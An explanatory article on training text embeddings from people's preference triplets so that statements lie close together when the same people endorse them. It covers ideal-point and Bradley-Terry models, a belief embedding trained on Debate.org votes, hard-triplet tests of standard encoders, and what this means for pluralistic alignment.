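# Learning text embeddings from people's preference triplets, and their use in pluralistic alignment

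## Statements, triplets and distances

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Every text gets a list of the same length, so a computer can treat texts as points in a space and measure the distances between them. Search tools use embeddings to find the passage that best answers a query, and analysts use them to group documents or spot duplicates. In most such spaces, two texts lie close together when they treat the same subject in similar words. A newer line of research tries to build spaces in which two statements lie close together when a person who agrees with one would also agree with the other. Researchers collect votes and ratings from many people and break them down into preference triplets, each of which records which of two statements better suits a person or a point of view. The method comes from mathematical psychology. Researchers have applied it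 to online debate and deliberation, and it is also relevant to pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect the differing values of many people instead of one average.

### What an encoder does

An encoder is the model that turns a text into its embedding. Nearly all current encoders begin as pretrained language models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, describe the usual design: the language model computes a vector for each word in its context, and a pooling step merges those vectors into one. The standard score for comparing two embeddings x and y is cosine similarity,

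cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so ranking texts by cosine and ranking them by distance give the same order.

Which texts end up near each other depends on training, and the common procedure is contrastive learning. Developers take a text, the anchor, and pair it with another text that belongs with it, the positive. Other texts serve as negatives. The loss for one anchor is

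−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the anchor's similarity to the positive, each sᵢ⁻ is its similarity to one of the negatives, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The loss falls as the positive moves towards the anchor and the negatives move away.

The embedding therefore depends heavily on where the pairs come from. The web supplies many of them, such as a page's title and body, a paper's title and abstract, a forum question and its answer, or a social media post and a comment under it. The two texts in such a pair share a subject but may not share an opinion. A post in favour of a new tax and a furious reply to it count as a positive pair, so training pulls them together. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a benchmarking guide, notes that no encoder is best for every task. A model that places paraphrases close together may not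 place a question close to its long answer.

Some encoders accept an instruction along with the text, but asking for one stance does not reliably exclude the other. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three encoders by putting an instruction such as "Find arguments supporting" in front of a claim and ranking a collection of arguments by their cosine similarity to the whole query. With the best of the three, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the arguments retrieved in one test addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. Deleting the stance words from the query changed its similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average, though those words should reverse the ranking.

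*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) distinguishes semantic similarity, which is likeness of topic, meaning and wording, from preferential similarity, which is the degree to which a person who endorses one text would endorse the other. "Close more streets to cars" and "Open more streets to cars" differ by one word, but hardly anyone would endorse both. "Children should be able to play outside their own front doors" shares almost no words with either, but many people who want streets closed to cars would endorse it. The two kinds of similarity overlap in everyday data because people who share a view often share a vocabulary, so a standard encoder gets some preferences right.

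### From votes to triplets

A preference triplet consists of an anchor a, a statement p that should lie closer to the anchor, and a statement n that should lie farther away. The anchor stands for a person or a view they hold. Blair and colleagues take much of their data from platforms such as Polis, where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. In their triplets, the anchor is something a participant wrote, p is a statement that participant rated higher, and n is one they rated lower.

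Suppose a resident writes "I want fewer cars in the centre", then agrees with three statements by other people and rejects two. Each accepted statement outranks each rejected one, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs. Adding the resident's own text as the anchor turns each pair into a triplet. The votes give no order among the three accepted statements, or between the two rejected ones. Ratings on a scale carry more information. Five statements with five different ratings yield ten pairs, though any tied pair drops out. In one of the surveys that Blair and colleagues use, 100 people rated a set of five statements about abortion, which produced 846 triplets out of a possible 1,000.

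Because each accepted statement is paired with each rejected one, people who vote on many statements can dominate the data. Someone who accepts 50 statements and rejects 50 contributes 2,500 triplets, against the resident's six. Large datasets can dominate in the same way. A single Polis conversation, from Bowling Green in Kentucky, accounts for 1.36 million of the 1.46 million triplets that Blair and colleagues assembled, although it has only 222 of their 1,462 participants. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets in which a scorer puts p closer to the anchor than n, and guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over the whole pool would mostly reflect Bowling Green, which is a good reason to compute it for each dataset and average the results, as Blair and colleagues do.

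Some triplets record which beliefs go together in a population, rather than any one person's preferences. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, built theirs from votes on the debating site Debate.org. The anchor is a belief, such as agreement with "Abortion is morally justified". The positive is another belief that people who hold the first one also tend to hold. The negative is the opposite stance, or a belief that often accompanies the opposite stance. No one needs to have compared the positive with the negative. If a devout voter supports abortion rights, triplets built from her own preferences will describe her accurately. But her combination of views is rare in the population data, and because Lee and colleagues sample frequent combinations more often, her votes have little influence compared with the common pattern.

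Psychologists were fitting spaces to judgements of the form "which of these is closer?" long before language models. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) collects such judgements with a technique from 1994, in which experts arrange 20 statements on a flat canvas by how similar they seem.

### Ideal points and the probability of a choice

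Building a space from triplets requires a rule that connects distance with preference. The psychologist Clyde Coombs began to develop one in the late 1940s. *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (Tversky, 1992), a memoir by a former student, explains his ideal-point model. People and options are points in the same space. Each person has an ideal point, the position they like best, and prefers option A to option B exactly when A is nearer to it.

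People can be anywhere in this space, but sharing it limits how they can rank things. For example, if three candidates are on a line from left to right, a voter to the left of all of them ranks them in that order, and a voter near the middle ranks the centrist first. No voter can rank both the left and right candidates above the centrist, because no point on the line is closer to both of them than to the centrist. This restriction makes the model testable, because if many voters did rank both extremes above the centrist, a single line would be the wrong space for them.

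Current work usually turns distance into a utility, a number for how much a person likes a statement. With the person's ideal point at u and the statement at x,

U = −‖u − x‖².

The Bradley-Terry model then converts the difference between two utilities into the probability that the person prefers p to n:

P(p over n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(p) − U(n)))).

Equal utilities give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as p's lead grows.

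In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate measures support for restricting cars and the second measures concern for people who need a car to get about. (The dimensions of a learned space have no labels.) The resident's ideal point is (1, 0.5). Statement p, "Close more streets, but exempt drivers with disabilities", is at (0.5, 1), and statement n, "Leave the streets as they are", is at (−0.5, 0.5). The squared distance from the resident to p is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and to n it is 1.5² + 0² = 2.25. The utilities are the negatives of these, −0.5 and −2.25. Their difference is 1.75, so the probability that the resident prefers p is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.75)), or about 85%. For a neighbour whose ideal point is (−0.5, 1), the same two statements are at squared distances of 1 and 0.25, so the difference in utility is −0.75 and the probability of preferring p is about 32%.

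Learning a space reverses this calculation by starting from known choices and looking for positions that make them probable. Each triplet has a loss of −log P. In the example, the loss is 0.16 if the resident preferred p and 1.91 if the resident preferred n. Training adjusts the encoder, or a map on top of it, to reduce the total loss. With a single negative, the contrastive loss used to train ordinary encoders reduces to the same expression, with similarity divided by τ in place of utility. The same kind of loss can therefore be used to sort texts by topic or by agreement, provided that the triplets record agreement in the second case.

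Coombs avoided such probabilities. He worked only with the order of distances because, according to Tversky, he thought probabilistic methods relied on strong assumptions that nobody could really check. The Bradley-Terry formula is one of those assumptions. Doubling every coordinate in the example doesn't change the order of the distances, but it raises the resident's probability of preferring p from 85% to 99.9%. A space can therefore give the correct order of a person's preferences and still be badly wrong about how firm they are.

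### One reward for everyone, or several kinds of pluralism

The Bradley-Terry model also underlies the usual way of aligning language models with human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model that gives every response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. For a prompt c and two responses l and r, the reward model assumes that

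P(l over r) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward(r, c) − reward(l, c))).

This formula has no term for the person who made the comparison. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model therefore assumes all users share one preference and can treat disagreement between them only as noise.

Suppose that 100 people compare l and r, and that 60 firmly prefer l while 40 firmly prefer r. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is log(60/40), about 0.41, which implies that each person has a 60% chance of choosing l, although none of them does. If everyone really did have a 60% chance of choosing l, the votes and the reward model would, on average, be the same. Training the language model on this reward pushes it towards l for everyone, including the 40 who prefer r. Reward models that give each user their own ideal point, such as those of Chen and colleagues, can distinguish the two situations,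 but only when the same users answer several comparisons.

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that variation between people is informative and that fitting an average discards it. The paper defines three ways a model can be pluralistic. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, October 2026), a survey, illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

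An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, which here are to expand access broadly, expand it with exemptions, or keep it as it is. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a perspective that someone specifies. If asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, it argues coherently from that priority. Under distributional pluralism, if 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model gives those answers in those proportions when many people ask.

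A model can meet one of these definitions and fail the others. A response that lays out all three positions doesn't show how many people hold each, and a model that matches the shares perfectly may still give a single user just one randomly chosen opinion. Each definition also requires a decision that no algorithm makes automatically: which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may ask for, or which population sets the proportions.

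Sorensen and colleagues suggest that one could find the Overton window for a question by surveying a population and clustering the answers, for example by semantic similarity. With embeddings from a standard encoder, "Close more streets to cars" and "Open more streets to cars" might well fall in the same cluster and count as a single view. An embedding space based on preferential similarity should keep them apart.

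Such a space is one of several ways to represent what people want. Wu and Bodhwani sort current practice into three types. Some systems rely on explicit descriptors such as country or age group, which identify a group but do not explain why anyone in it holds a belief. Others use observed judgements, including ratings and comparisons. These are better evidence of what people prefer, although respondents can choose only among the options they are given. When there is little direct evidence, a system may use the judgements it has to infer a value profile in words, a mixture of reward functions, or a learned embedding. However, an inferred dimension can predict choices well without corresponding to any value or community that people would recognise as theirs.

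Wu and Bodhwani also separate pluralism from personalization. A system can predict one user's preferences accurately without representing the disagreements in a population, and one that matches the share of people who hold each view may still serve a particular user poorly. When triplets come from individual votes, triplet accuracy measures personalization, because it tests whether a space orders statements correctly for the people who voted. A claim about a whole population also needs evidence about who the voters were and how many other people share their views.

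## A belief space trained on debate votes

On Debate.org, two users argued opposite sides of a proposition, and other users read the exchange and voted. Lee and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) used the site's archive to train an encoder that places beliefs close together when the same people tend to hold them. The archive covers October 2007 to September 2018, and its propositions range from "Abortion is morally justified" to "Batman could beat Spiderman in a fight".

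### Turning votes into training data

Voters could mark a debate on seven items. Lee and colleagues used the one that recorded which side the voter agreed with after the debate. They dropped ties and counted the two debaters as voters for their own sides. Some titles, such as "Rap battle", expressed no belief, so the researchers had GPT-4 judge all 68,900 and removed the 8,914 it rejected. In a sample of 50 titles, GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of three of the study's authors 88% of the time. It was not entirely consistent, since it rejected "should gay marriage be legal?" but accepted "Should gay marriage be allowed???".

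This left 59,986 titles and 40,280 users. The paper gives the number of votes as 197,306 in its results and 192,307 in its methods. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reports the lower figure, which comes to 4.77 votes per user.

Each vote becomes a sentence. A vote for the first title above becomes "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified", and a vote against it replaces "agree" with "disagree". Each sentence serves in turn as an anchor. Lee and colleagues list all the other beliefs of the people who hold the anchor, keeping repeats, and randomly draw up to five positives from the list, so a belief shared by 30 of those people is ten times as likely to be drawn as one shared by three. They also draw up to five negatives from the opposite stance and the other beliefs of people who hold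 it. Combining every positive with every negative gives at most 25 triplets per anchor, and about 1.35 million for training. The same belief can be a positive for an anchor in some triplets and a negative for it in others, so the encoder learns degrees of closeness.

Most of these lists are short. The titles yield almost 120,000 possible sentences, with only about 1.6 votes for each, so a typical list contains the other votes of one or two people. Lee and colleagues linked every pair of beliefs that any user held together, which gave 5.8 million links. Only 119,123 links, about 2%, remained when they kept those shared by at least two users, within the largest connected group. A single list is therefore poor evidence of which beliefs go together, but the encoder takes the titles as input, so it can pool evidence from many debates on nearly the same question, worded differently.

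The encoder is a version of Sentence-BERT, a design for comparing whole sentences. Its pooling step, as *Sentence-BERT* (2019) explains, averages the word vectors by default, and here each sentence becomes a list of 768 numbers. Lee and colleagues tuned it with a triplet loss, which for an anchor a, a positive p and a negative n is

L = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 5, 0).

The 5 is a margin. If the positive is 12 units from the anchor and the negative is 14 units away, the order is correct, but the loss is 12 − 14 + 5 = 3, so training continues to separate them. Once the negative is at least 17 units away, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. A Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens.

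### Why the untuned encoder does worse than guessing

Lee and colleagues trained on four-fifths of the debates, tested on the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. They did the same with plain BERT, an older encoder not designed for comparing sentences. They also checked each encoder on a standard semantic similarity benchmark, where the score is the rank correlation between the encoder's similarities and human ratings.

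| Encoder | Training triplets | Unseen triplets | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, untuned | 39.7% | 37.6% | 0.877 |
| Sentence-BERT, tuned | 94.6% | 67.4% | 0.718 |
| BERT, untuned | 37.6% | 35.6% | 0.615 |
| BERT, tuned | 93.3% | 66.9% | 0.476 |

Tuning raised Sentence-BERT's accuracy on unseen triplets by about 30 points. The gap between 94.6% and 67.4% means much of what the model learned about the training debates did not carry over to new ones.

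The untuned score of 37.6% is well below chance. *Neural embedding of beliefs reveals the role of relative dissonance* (Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, suggests that untuned models do badly because they place the "agree" and "disagree" versions of the same title close together. In many triplets, the negative is the anchor with one word changed and the positive is about a different subject, so an encoder that relies on wording will choose the negative.

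Few such triplets would be needed to produce the result. If a quarter of all triplets used the direct opposite as the negative, and the untuned encoder got all of these wrong and half of the others right, its accuracy would be 37.5%. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), a study of similarity thresholds in AI agents, produced a more extreme case by comparing closely worded opposites with differently worded agreements. In 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, every opposite had a higher similarity score than every agreement. With a balanced set of pairs, the same encoders ranged from slightly below chance to fairly good. Blair and colleagues later deliberately built this conflict between stance and wording into their "hard triplets".

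If a quarter of the triplets involve direct opposites, an encoder that learned only to push opposites apart, and performed at chance on the rest, would score 62.5%. The true share may differ from a quarter, but some of the 30-point gain in triplet accuracy after tuning must come from separating opposites. The gain alone is therefore weak evidence that the encoder learned how beliefs on different subjects go together.

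What the model learns from belief triplets also conflicts with the usual measure of semantic similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a scale on which two texts on different topics score 0, while two that share a topic but are not equivalent score 0.2. Opposite views on abortion should therefore be somewhat closer than a view on abortion and a view on same-sex marriage. Belief triplets often require the reverse, so part of the fall in score from 0.877 to 0.718 is an intended effect of the training. The starting score was also inflated, because this version of Sentence-BERT had already been trained on the similarity benchmark, as the "stsb" in its full name indicates.

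Losing too much semantic accuracy would still be a problem, since the encoder has to capture the meaning of titles from debates it wasn't trained on. Tuned BERT does almost as well as tuned Sentence-BERT on unseen triplets, but its similarity score is only 0.476. Starting from an encoder built for sentences preserved more of the general meaning without reducing belief accuracy.

### The map of beliefs

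The shape of the space is better evidence that the encoder learned associations across subjects. Before tuning, the space mainly separates sentences that begin "I agree" from those that begin "I disagree", whatever they are about. After tuning, the two kinds mix. Beliefs about God form two clusters, each containing both kinds of sentence. This makes sense, because a believer would agree with "God exists" and disagree with "Religion is a modern day myth". Beliefs about abortion also form two clusters, and opposition to abortion lies on the same side of the map's main axis as belief in God. Beliefs about broad subjects such as education do not split this way.

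Lee and colleagues placed people on the map by averaging their beliefs. A user with N beliefs b₁, …, b_N is at

u = (b₁ + … + b_N) / N.

Users could also state their party, religion and position on 48 issues in their profiles, but the model was not trained on this information. Republicans separate from Democrats, and Christians from atheists, along the main axis of the tuned space, whereas they overlap in the untuned space. For each of the 48 issues, Lee and colleagues measured the distance between the average supporter and the average opponent. Across issues, this distance had a correlation of 0.627 with the gap in support between the two parties. Gay marriage had the largest distance, while smoking bans, term limits and free trade had some of the smallest.

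This structure came from the text as well as the votes. Lee and colleagues also built a network from the votes alone, linking beliefs held by the same users, and ran two standard community-detection algorithms on it. Beliefs about God and abortion were scattered across the communities, and a similar network of users did not separate them by party. Without the text, the network links two debates on the same question only if someone voted in both.

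The map probably looks neater than it would for new debates, since most of the beliefs on it come from debates used in training. The profiles are a fairer check because users filled them in separately.

### Predicting one person's next vote

To predict how someone will vote in a new debate, Lee and colleagues embed the "agree" and "disagree" sentences for its title and choose whichever is nearer to the user's average embedding. They tested this on roughly 10,000 users in each split, with about 11 earlier votes per user. The tuned encoder was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the untuned encoder and 53.2% for always guessing the more common side. Llama 2, a language model prompted with a user's earlier beliefs, was right 53.7% of the time. Malone and colleagues later tested nine newer models on votes from the same site.

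Tuning added 30 points of triplet accuracy but only 2.5 points here. The untuned encoder may also have reached 56.5% without capturing much about people's beliefs. Its space is divided mainly by the words "agree" and "disagree", so someone who has mostly agreed in the past will tend to be nearer the "agree" side of any new debate. Tuning made a larger difference to macro F1, which averages performance on the two sides and so penalises favouring one of them. That score rose from 0.527 to 0.590, though the tuned encoder still gets about four votes in ten wrong.

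The map can be clear even when individual predictions are poor, because averaging over many people cancels out their quirks. Democrats can be well to one side of Republicans on average even if many individuals take the other party's usual side on any given question. Knowing that opposition to abortion usually goes with belief in God helps describe a population, but it's much less useful for guessing what a particular Christian thinks about a particular proposal.

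Accuracy rose almost steadily with the number of earlier votes a user had cast, but most users had cast very few. Votes on religion and philosophy were easier to predict than votes on sports or games, where someone's other beliefs offer few clues. The overall result didn't depend on politics, since accuracy was 60.0% when Lee and colleagues left out all political debates. Accuracy fell to 56.7% in a stricter test on people whose votes weren't used in training.

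### Relative dissonance

Predictions were also more reliable when one side of a debate was much nearer to the user than the other. Lee and colleagues express this as relative dissonance,

d* = (d_max − d_min) / d_min,

where d_min is the distance from the user's average to the nearer side and d_max is the distance to the farther one. If the two sides are 20 and 24 units away, d* is 4/20 = 0.2. If they are 20 and 50 units away, d* is 1.5. People chose the nearer side about half the time when d* was close to 0 and almost always when it was around 1.5, and the increase between these points was roughly linear. On a straight line between them, a d* of 0.2 implies a 57% chance of choosing the nearer side. The overall accuracy of 59% corresponds to an average d* of about 0.27, so in a typical debate the two sides were not very different in distance.

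An advantage of d* over a Bradley-Terry probability is that it stays the same if every distance doubles. Both sides can still be so far from the user that distance becomes uninformative. Accuracy fell to chance when their average distance was about 33 units.

The name refers to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information conflicts with their beliefs. Lee and colleagues use the word broadly, to mean distance from a user's earlier beliefs, and they see the linear relationship as consistent with the theory. But they did not measure discomfort, and the same pattern would appear if people had stable opinions and felt no conflict, because a model with any predictive power should do better where the two options look most different. It is safer to read d* as a measure of how much to trust a prediction.

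### People with scattered views

An average describes some people better than others. Lee and colleagues measure how widely a person's beliefs are spread with an effective radius, the root-mean-square distance of the beliefs from their average:

r = √( (‖b₁ − u‖² + … + ‖b_N − u‖²) / N ).

Among people with similar numbers of earlier votes, those with a larger radius chose the nearer side less often. With political debates excluded, each extra unit of radius was associated with a drop in accuracy of about one percentage point. In two smaller tests, on new users and on later debates, the estimated association was also negative but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, Christians and atheists, or men and women.

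The problem with choosing the side of a debate nearer to u, the average of a person's beliefs, is that every earlier vote counts equally, however little it has to do with the new question. For any point x, the mean squared distance from the person's beliefs to x equals ‖u − x‖² + r², where r² is the beliefs' mean squared distance from u. Since r is the same for both sides, the side nearer to u is also the one with the smaller mean squared distance to all of the person's beliefs.

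In a one-dimensional example, religious conservative beliefs are negative and secular liberal ones are positive. A churchgoer has two beliefs about God at −6 and two at +6, in favour of abortion rights and same-sex marriage, so her average is 0 and her radius is 6. In a new debate about God, the religious side is at −6 and the secular side is at +5. The model predicts that she will take the secular side because it is nearer to 0, even though two of her beliefs are exactly where the religious side is. Someone with four lukewarm beliefs at −1, −1, 1 and 1 would have the same average and get the same prediction. A rule that gave more weight to earlier votes on the same subject could tell the two people apart.

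The real space has 768 dimensions, so views on God and abortion need not cancel out so neatly. But tuning compresses the space, so that the ten directions along which beliefs vary most account for 68.9% of the variation, up from 40.1%. Views on God and views on abortion both divide along the first of these directions. This alignment helps represent people whose opinions follow the usual pattern, but probably makes the churchgoer harder to represent.

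### Who cast the votes

The usual pattern reflects a mostly American debating site and its most active users. Malone and colleagues found that the 14% of users with at least five recorded beliefs supplied about 62% of all recorded beliefs. When Lee and colleagues capped each user at 100 debates, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 57.7%.

Many of the "votes" are the sides debaters took in their own debates. If both debaters count in each of the 65,861 debates that remained after filtering, debaters' sides make up about two-thirds of all votes. Some people argue a side for practice or fun, and Malone and colleagues caution that recorded stances may not reflect what users believed.

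Lee and colleagues also warn that the associations may be out of date. They tested this over a short period by training on debates up to October 2015 and predicting votes in later ones. Accuracy was 57.4%, so many of the associations lasted at least a few years, but the data end in 2018.

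## Testing whether standard embeddings track agreement

Nearly identical statements with opposite meanings misled untuned encoders on Debate.org. People seldom produce such pairs when they write in their own words, and most standard encoders do better than guessing on their statements. Blair and colleagues investigated whether the encoders do better because statements with nearby embeddings express compatible views, or only because people who agree tend to write alike.

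### Eleven datasets of very different sizes

Blair and colleagues took their data from three sources. The first is a set of surveys from research on generative social choice, which uses language models to write a few statements that represent a population. Survey participants wrote their opinions and rated AI-written statements from 0 to 6. The second is Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, where people answered open-ended questions and then agreed or disagreed with other people's answers. The third is Polis, from which the researchers kept only participants who had written at least one comment and voted on at least five by others.

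| Source | Topic | People | Statements | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social choice surveys | Abortion, first survey | 100 | 5 | 846 |
| | Abortion, second survey | 100 | 10 | 3,513 |
| | Chatbot personalization | 100 | 6 | 1,104 |
| Remesh | Campus protests | 298 | 1,011 | 21,989 |
| | Foreign intervention | 289 | 764 | 12,428 |
| | Right to assemble | 295 | 1,274 | 28,340 |
| Polis | Seattle minimum wage | 13 | 29 | 1,103 |
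| | Bowling Green | 222 | 607 | 1,363,191 |
| | Brexit | 11 | 50 | 2,468 |
| | Canadian electoral reform | 19 | 151 | 19,366 |
| | Universal basic income | 15 | 51 | 4,643 |
| Total | | 1,462 | 3,958 | 1,458,991 |

Weighting the datasets equally keeps Bowling Green, which has about 93% of the triplets, from dominating the average, but it gives the small datasets too much influence. The other four Polis datasets have only 58 people between them, 4% of the total, yet they make up more than a third of the average. The reported accuracies cover only the participants set aside for testing, which leaves 19 people in those four datasets. A gap of a few points on one of these datasets may be due to one or two people.

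Using someone's own text as the anchor assumes that they agree with it. Polis also assumes this when it records an "agree" vote for whoever submits a statement. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, tested this assumption on a large collection of Polis conversations by predicting authors' views of their own statements from their earlier votes and the correlations between other people's votes on those statements. By this method, authors would probably reject 18.5% of the 6,980 statements with enough data. The method is imprecise, since it predicted only slightly more support for people's own statements than for the next ones they voted on. Still, some people may disagree with the text used as their anchor.

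In the second abortion survey, participants wrote only explanations of their ratings, so their anchors are about the statements they were rating. This may make the survey's triplets easier than those from an open discussion.

### Splitting the cosine score

Blair and colleagues assume that, on any one topic, a few directions in the embedding space carry stance and values. The remaining directions carry everything else, such as style, vocabulary and subtopic, or "wording" for short. Let a_S be the part of the anchor's embedding that lies along the stance directions and a_W the rest, and split p and n in the same way. For embeddings of length 1, the difference between the two similarities is

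cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = a_S · (p_S − n_S) + a_W · (p_W − n_W).

This difference is the cosine margin, and the triplet is ordered correctly when the margin is positive. The first term is the contribution from stance, and the second is the contribution from wording. Cosine weights the two terms equally, so when they have opposite signs, the one with the larger magnitude determines the order.

Suppose the space has two coordinates, stance and then wording, and the anchor is at (0.6, 0.8). The match shares the anchor's stance and is at (0.6, −0.8), while the distractor shares its wording and is at (−0.6, 0.8). The stance part of the margin is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.72, and the wording part is 0.8 × (−0.8 − 0.8) = −1.28. The margin is −0.56, so cosine ranks the distractor first. Under the ideal-point model, only the stance coordinate matters. The match is at distance 0 from the person and the distractor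 is at distance 1.2, so the difference in utility is 1.2² = 1.44 and the person would choose the match about 81% of the time.

Cosine can also mislead when wording plays no part. In the ideal-point model, the difference in utility is

U(p) − U(n) = 2 a_S · (p_S − n_S) + ‖n_S‖² − ‖p_S‖².

Cosine omits the last two terms, which penalise statements that go further than the person does. For example, a mild supporter with a stance of 0.3 might choose between a mild statement at 0.3 and a strong one at 0.9. The stance part of the cosine margin is 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −0.18, which favours the strong statement, although the mild one matches the person's stance exactly. The full formula gives −0.36 + 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.36, which favours the mild statement. Cosine would therefore be biased towards statements more extreme than a moderate person's own view even if stance were perfectly separated from wording.

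Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe the same difficulty in social measurement generally. For example, researchers may measure scientific novelty as the distance between the embeddings of a new paper and earlier work. If the topical part of each embedding is much larger than the part that reflects novelty, a high cosine similarity mostly means the papers share a topic. Li, Yu and colleagues recommend testing whether such a measure follows the intended concept rather than topic, style or length.

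### Approval rises with similarity

Researchers cannot tell in advance which directions in an embedding encode stance, so Blair and colleagues first tested whether overall similarity tracks agreement. In the eight Remesh and Polis datasets, they measured the cosine similarity between each participant's text and every statement the participant voted on. They then divided these pairs into five equal bands, from least to most similar, and calculated the approval rate in each. With all four encoders, approval rose from each band to the next, and was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar band than in the least similar.

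Similarity therefore helps predict approval, but the reason could be shared stance or vocabulary that people with the same stance happen to share. General popularity may also contribute. Gelauff found that 81.7% of Polis statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. If widely liked statements use phrasing close to everyone's, approval will rise with similarity even when the encoder detects nothing about the individual.

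Pooling the eight datasets may also exaggerate the rise. A conversation with unusually high approval and unusually similar statements would add many approved pairs to the nearest band. Triplets avoid this problem because each compares two statements that the same person voted on in the same conversation, but they do not remove the effect of popularity. Replacing each anchor with another participant's text would show how much accuracy remains without information about the voter.

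### Hard triplets

To separate stance from wording, Blair and colleagues built hard triplets, in which the two conflict. They gave GPT-4o a text by a real participant and asked for two rewrites, a match and a distractor. The match had to keep the stance and values while sharing as few words as possible with the original. The distractor had to reverse the stance while keeping almost all the words.

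In one example, the participant wants something to be legal and thinks religion has no place in the politics of a free country. The distractor changes "legal" to "illegal" and gives religion a place in politics, but leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The match uses different words to argue that real freedom requires laws without religious influence. With the encoder sentence-T5-XL, the distractor's similarity to the original is 0.87, higher than the match's 0.82.

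In a sample of 2,000 sets of rewrites from the same prompt, Blair and colleagues found that the average word overlap with the anchors was 12% for matches and 70% for distractors. Overlap is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. For the test itself, they made 875 hard triplets, up to 100 from each dataset.

| Encoder | Ordinary triplets | Hard triplets |
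|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

Sentence-T5-XL's accuracy falls to about chance. The other three do much worse, and BGE-large picks the distractor more than nine times in ten.

Nobody voted on these rewrites, so the accuracy of the labels depends on GPT-4o having followed its instructions. Even the published example is imperfect, because its match drops the claim about legality, and someone could want secular laws while opposing this particular one. But doubtful cases like this can't explain a score of 6.3%, because nearly all the labels would have to be wrong.

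### Where the ordinary accuracy comes from

Blair and colleagues think the fall in accuracy suggests that the preference signal on ordinary data comes "almost entirely" from wording that happens to correlate with preferences. The hard triplets directly support a narrower claim, that embeddings usually follow wording rather than stance when GPT-4o makes the two conflict as sharply as it can. They are much weaker evidence of what embeddings follow in ordinary triplets, where the conflict may be mild or absent.

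The two-coordinate example shows why. An encoder that arranged all texts that way would get every hard triplet wrong. But if two statements both have the anchor's wording coordinate of 0.8, and one has a stance of 0.6 and the other −0.6, the wording part of the margin is zero, the stance part is still 0.72, and cosine similarity ranks them correctly. If all ordinary triplets were like this, the encoder would score 100% on them and 0% on the hard ones, and its success on the ordinary ones would come entirely from stance.

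Real triplets must lie between these extremes, but a word overlap of 70% between opposing statements is unusual. In the training data of Sparacino and colleagues, standard pairs of arguments overlapped by about 9% on average. When neither statement in a triplet copies the anchor's wording, even a weak stance signal could decide their order.

Tests that balance the wording do find such a signal. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* compared reversed instructions with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words. A BGE encoder scored the paraphrase above the reversal in 90% of all possible comparisons on one task and 79% on another. The samples had only ten pairs of each kind and consisted of short instructions, not opinions. Even so, these figures are much higher than BGE-large's 6.3% on hard triplets.

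*NSFL* (2026) reports results for BGE-Large-v1.5 on NevIR, a benchmark of paired queries that differ by a single negation. Each pair comes with two documents, one correct for each query. An encoder that ignored the negation would rank the same document first both times and get exactly one query right. BGE-Large got 61.1% of individual queries right and both queries right in 25.6% of pairs, so it got exactly one right in about 71% of pairs and neither in about 3%. The negation usually didn't change the ranking, but when it did, both rankings were correct nearly nine times in ten.

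Of the four encoders in the table, the two that do best on hard triplets also do best on ordinary ones. This is what we would expect if sensitivity to stance helps with both, but four encoders are too few to establish a pattern. Blair and colleagues also found that a projection learned from votes can recover stance from sentence-T5-XL's unchanged embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain information about stance, but this result doesn't show how much that information affects the ordinary cosine score.

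A direct test would use ordinary triplets in which both statements share equally many words with the anchor. If accuracy fell to about 50%, that would support the claim that the success comes "almost entirely" from wording, at least as far as vocabulary is concerned. If it stayed near 60%, stance or general popularity would have to explain most of the success. Until someone runs that test, the share due to wording remains unknown. The hard triplets do show that cosine similarity is fragile. It is likely to fail when participants answer a statement by editing it, for example by resubmitting a proposal on Polis with "not" added.

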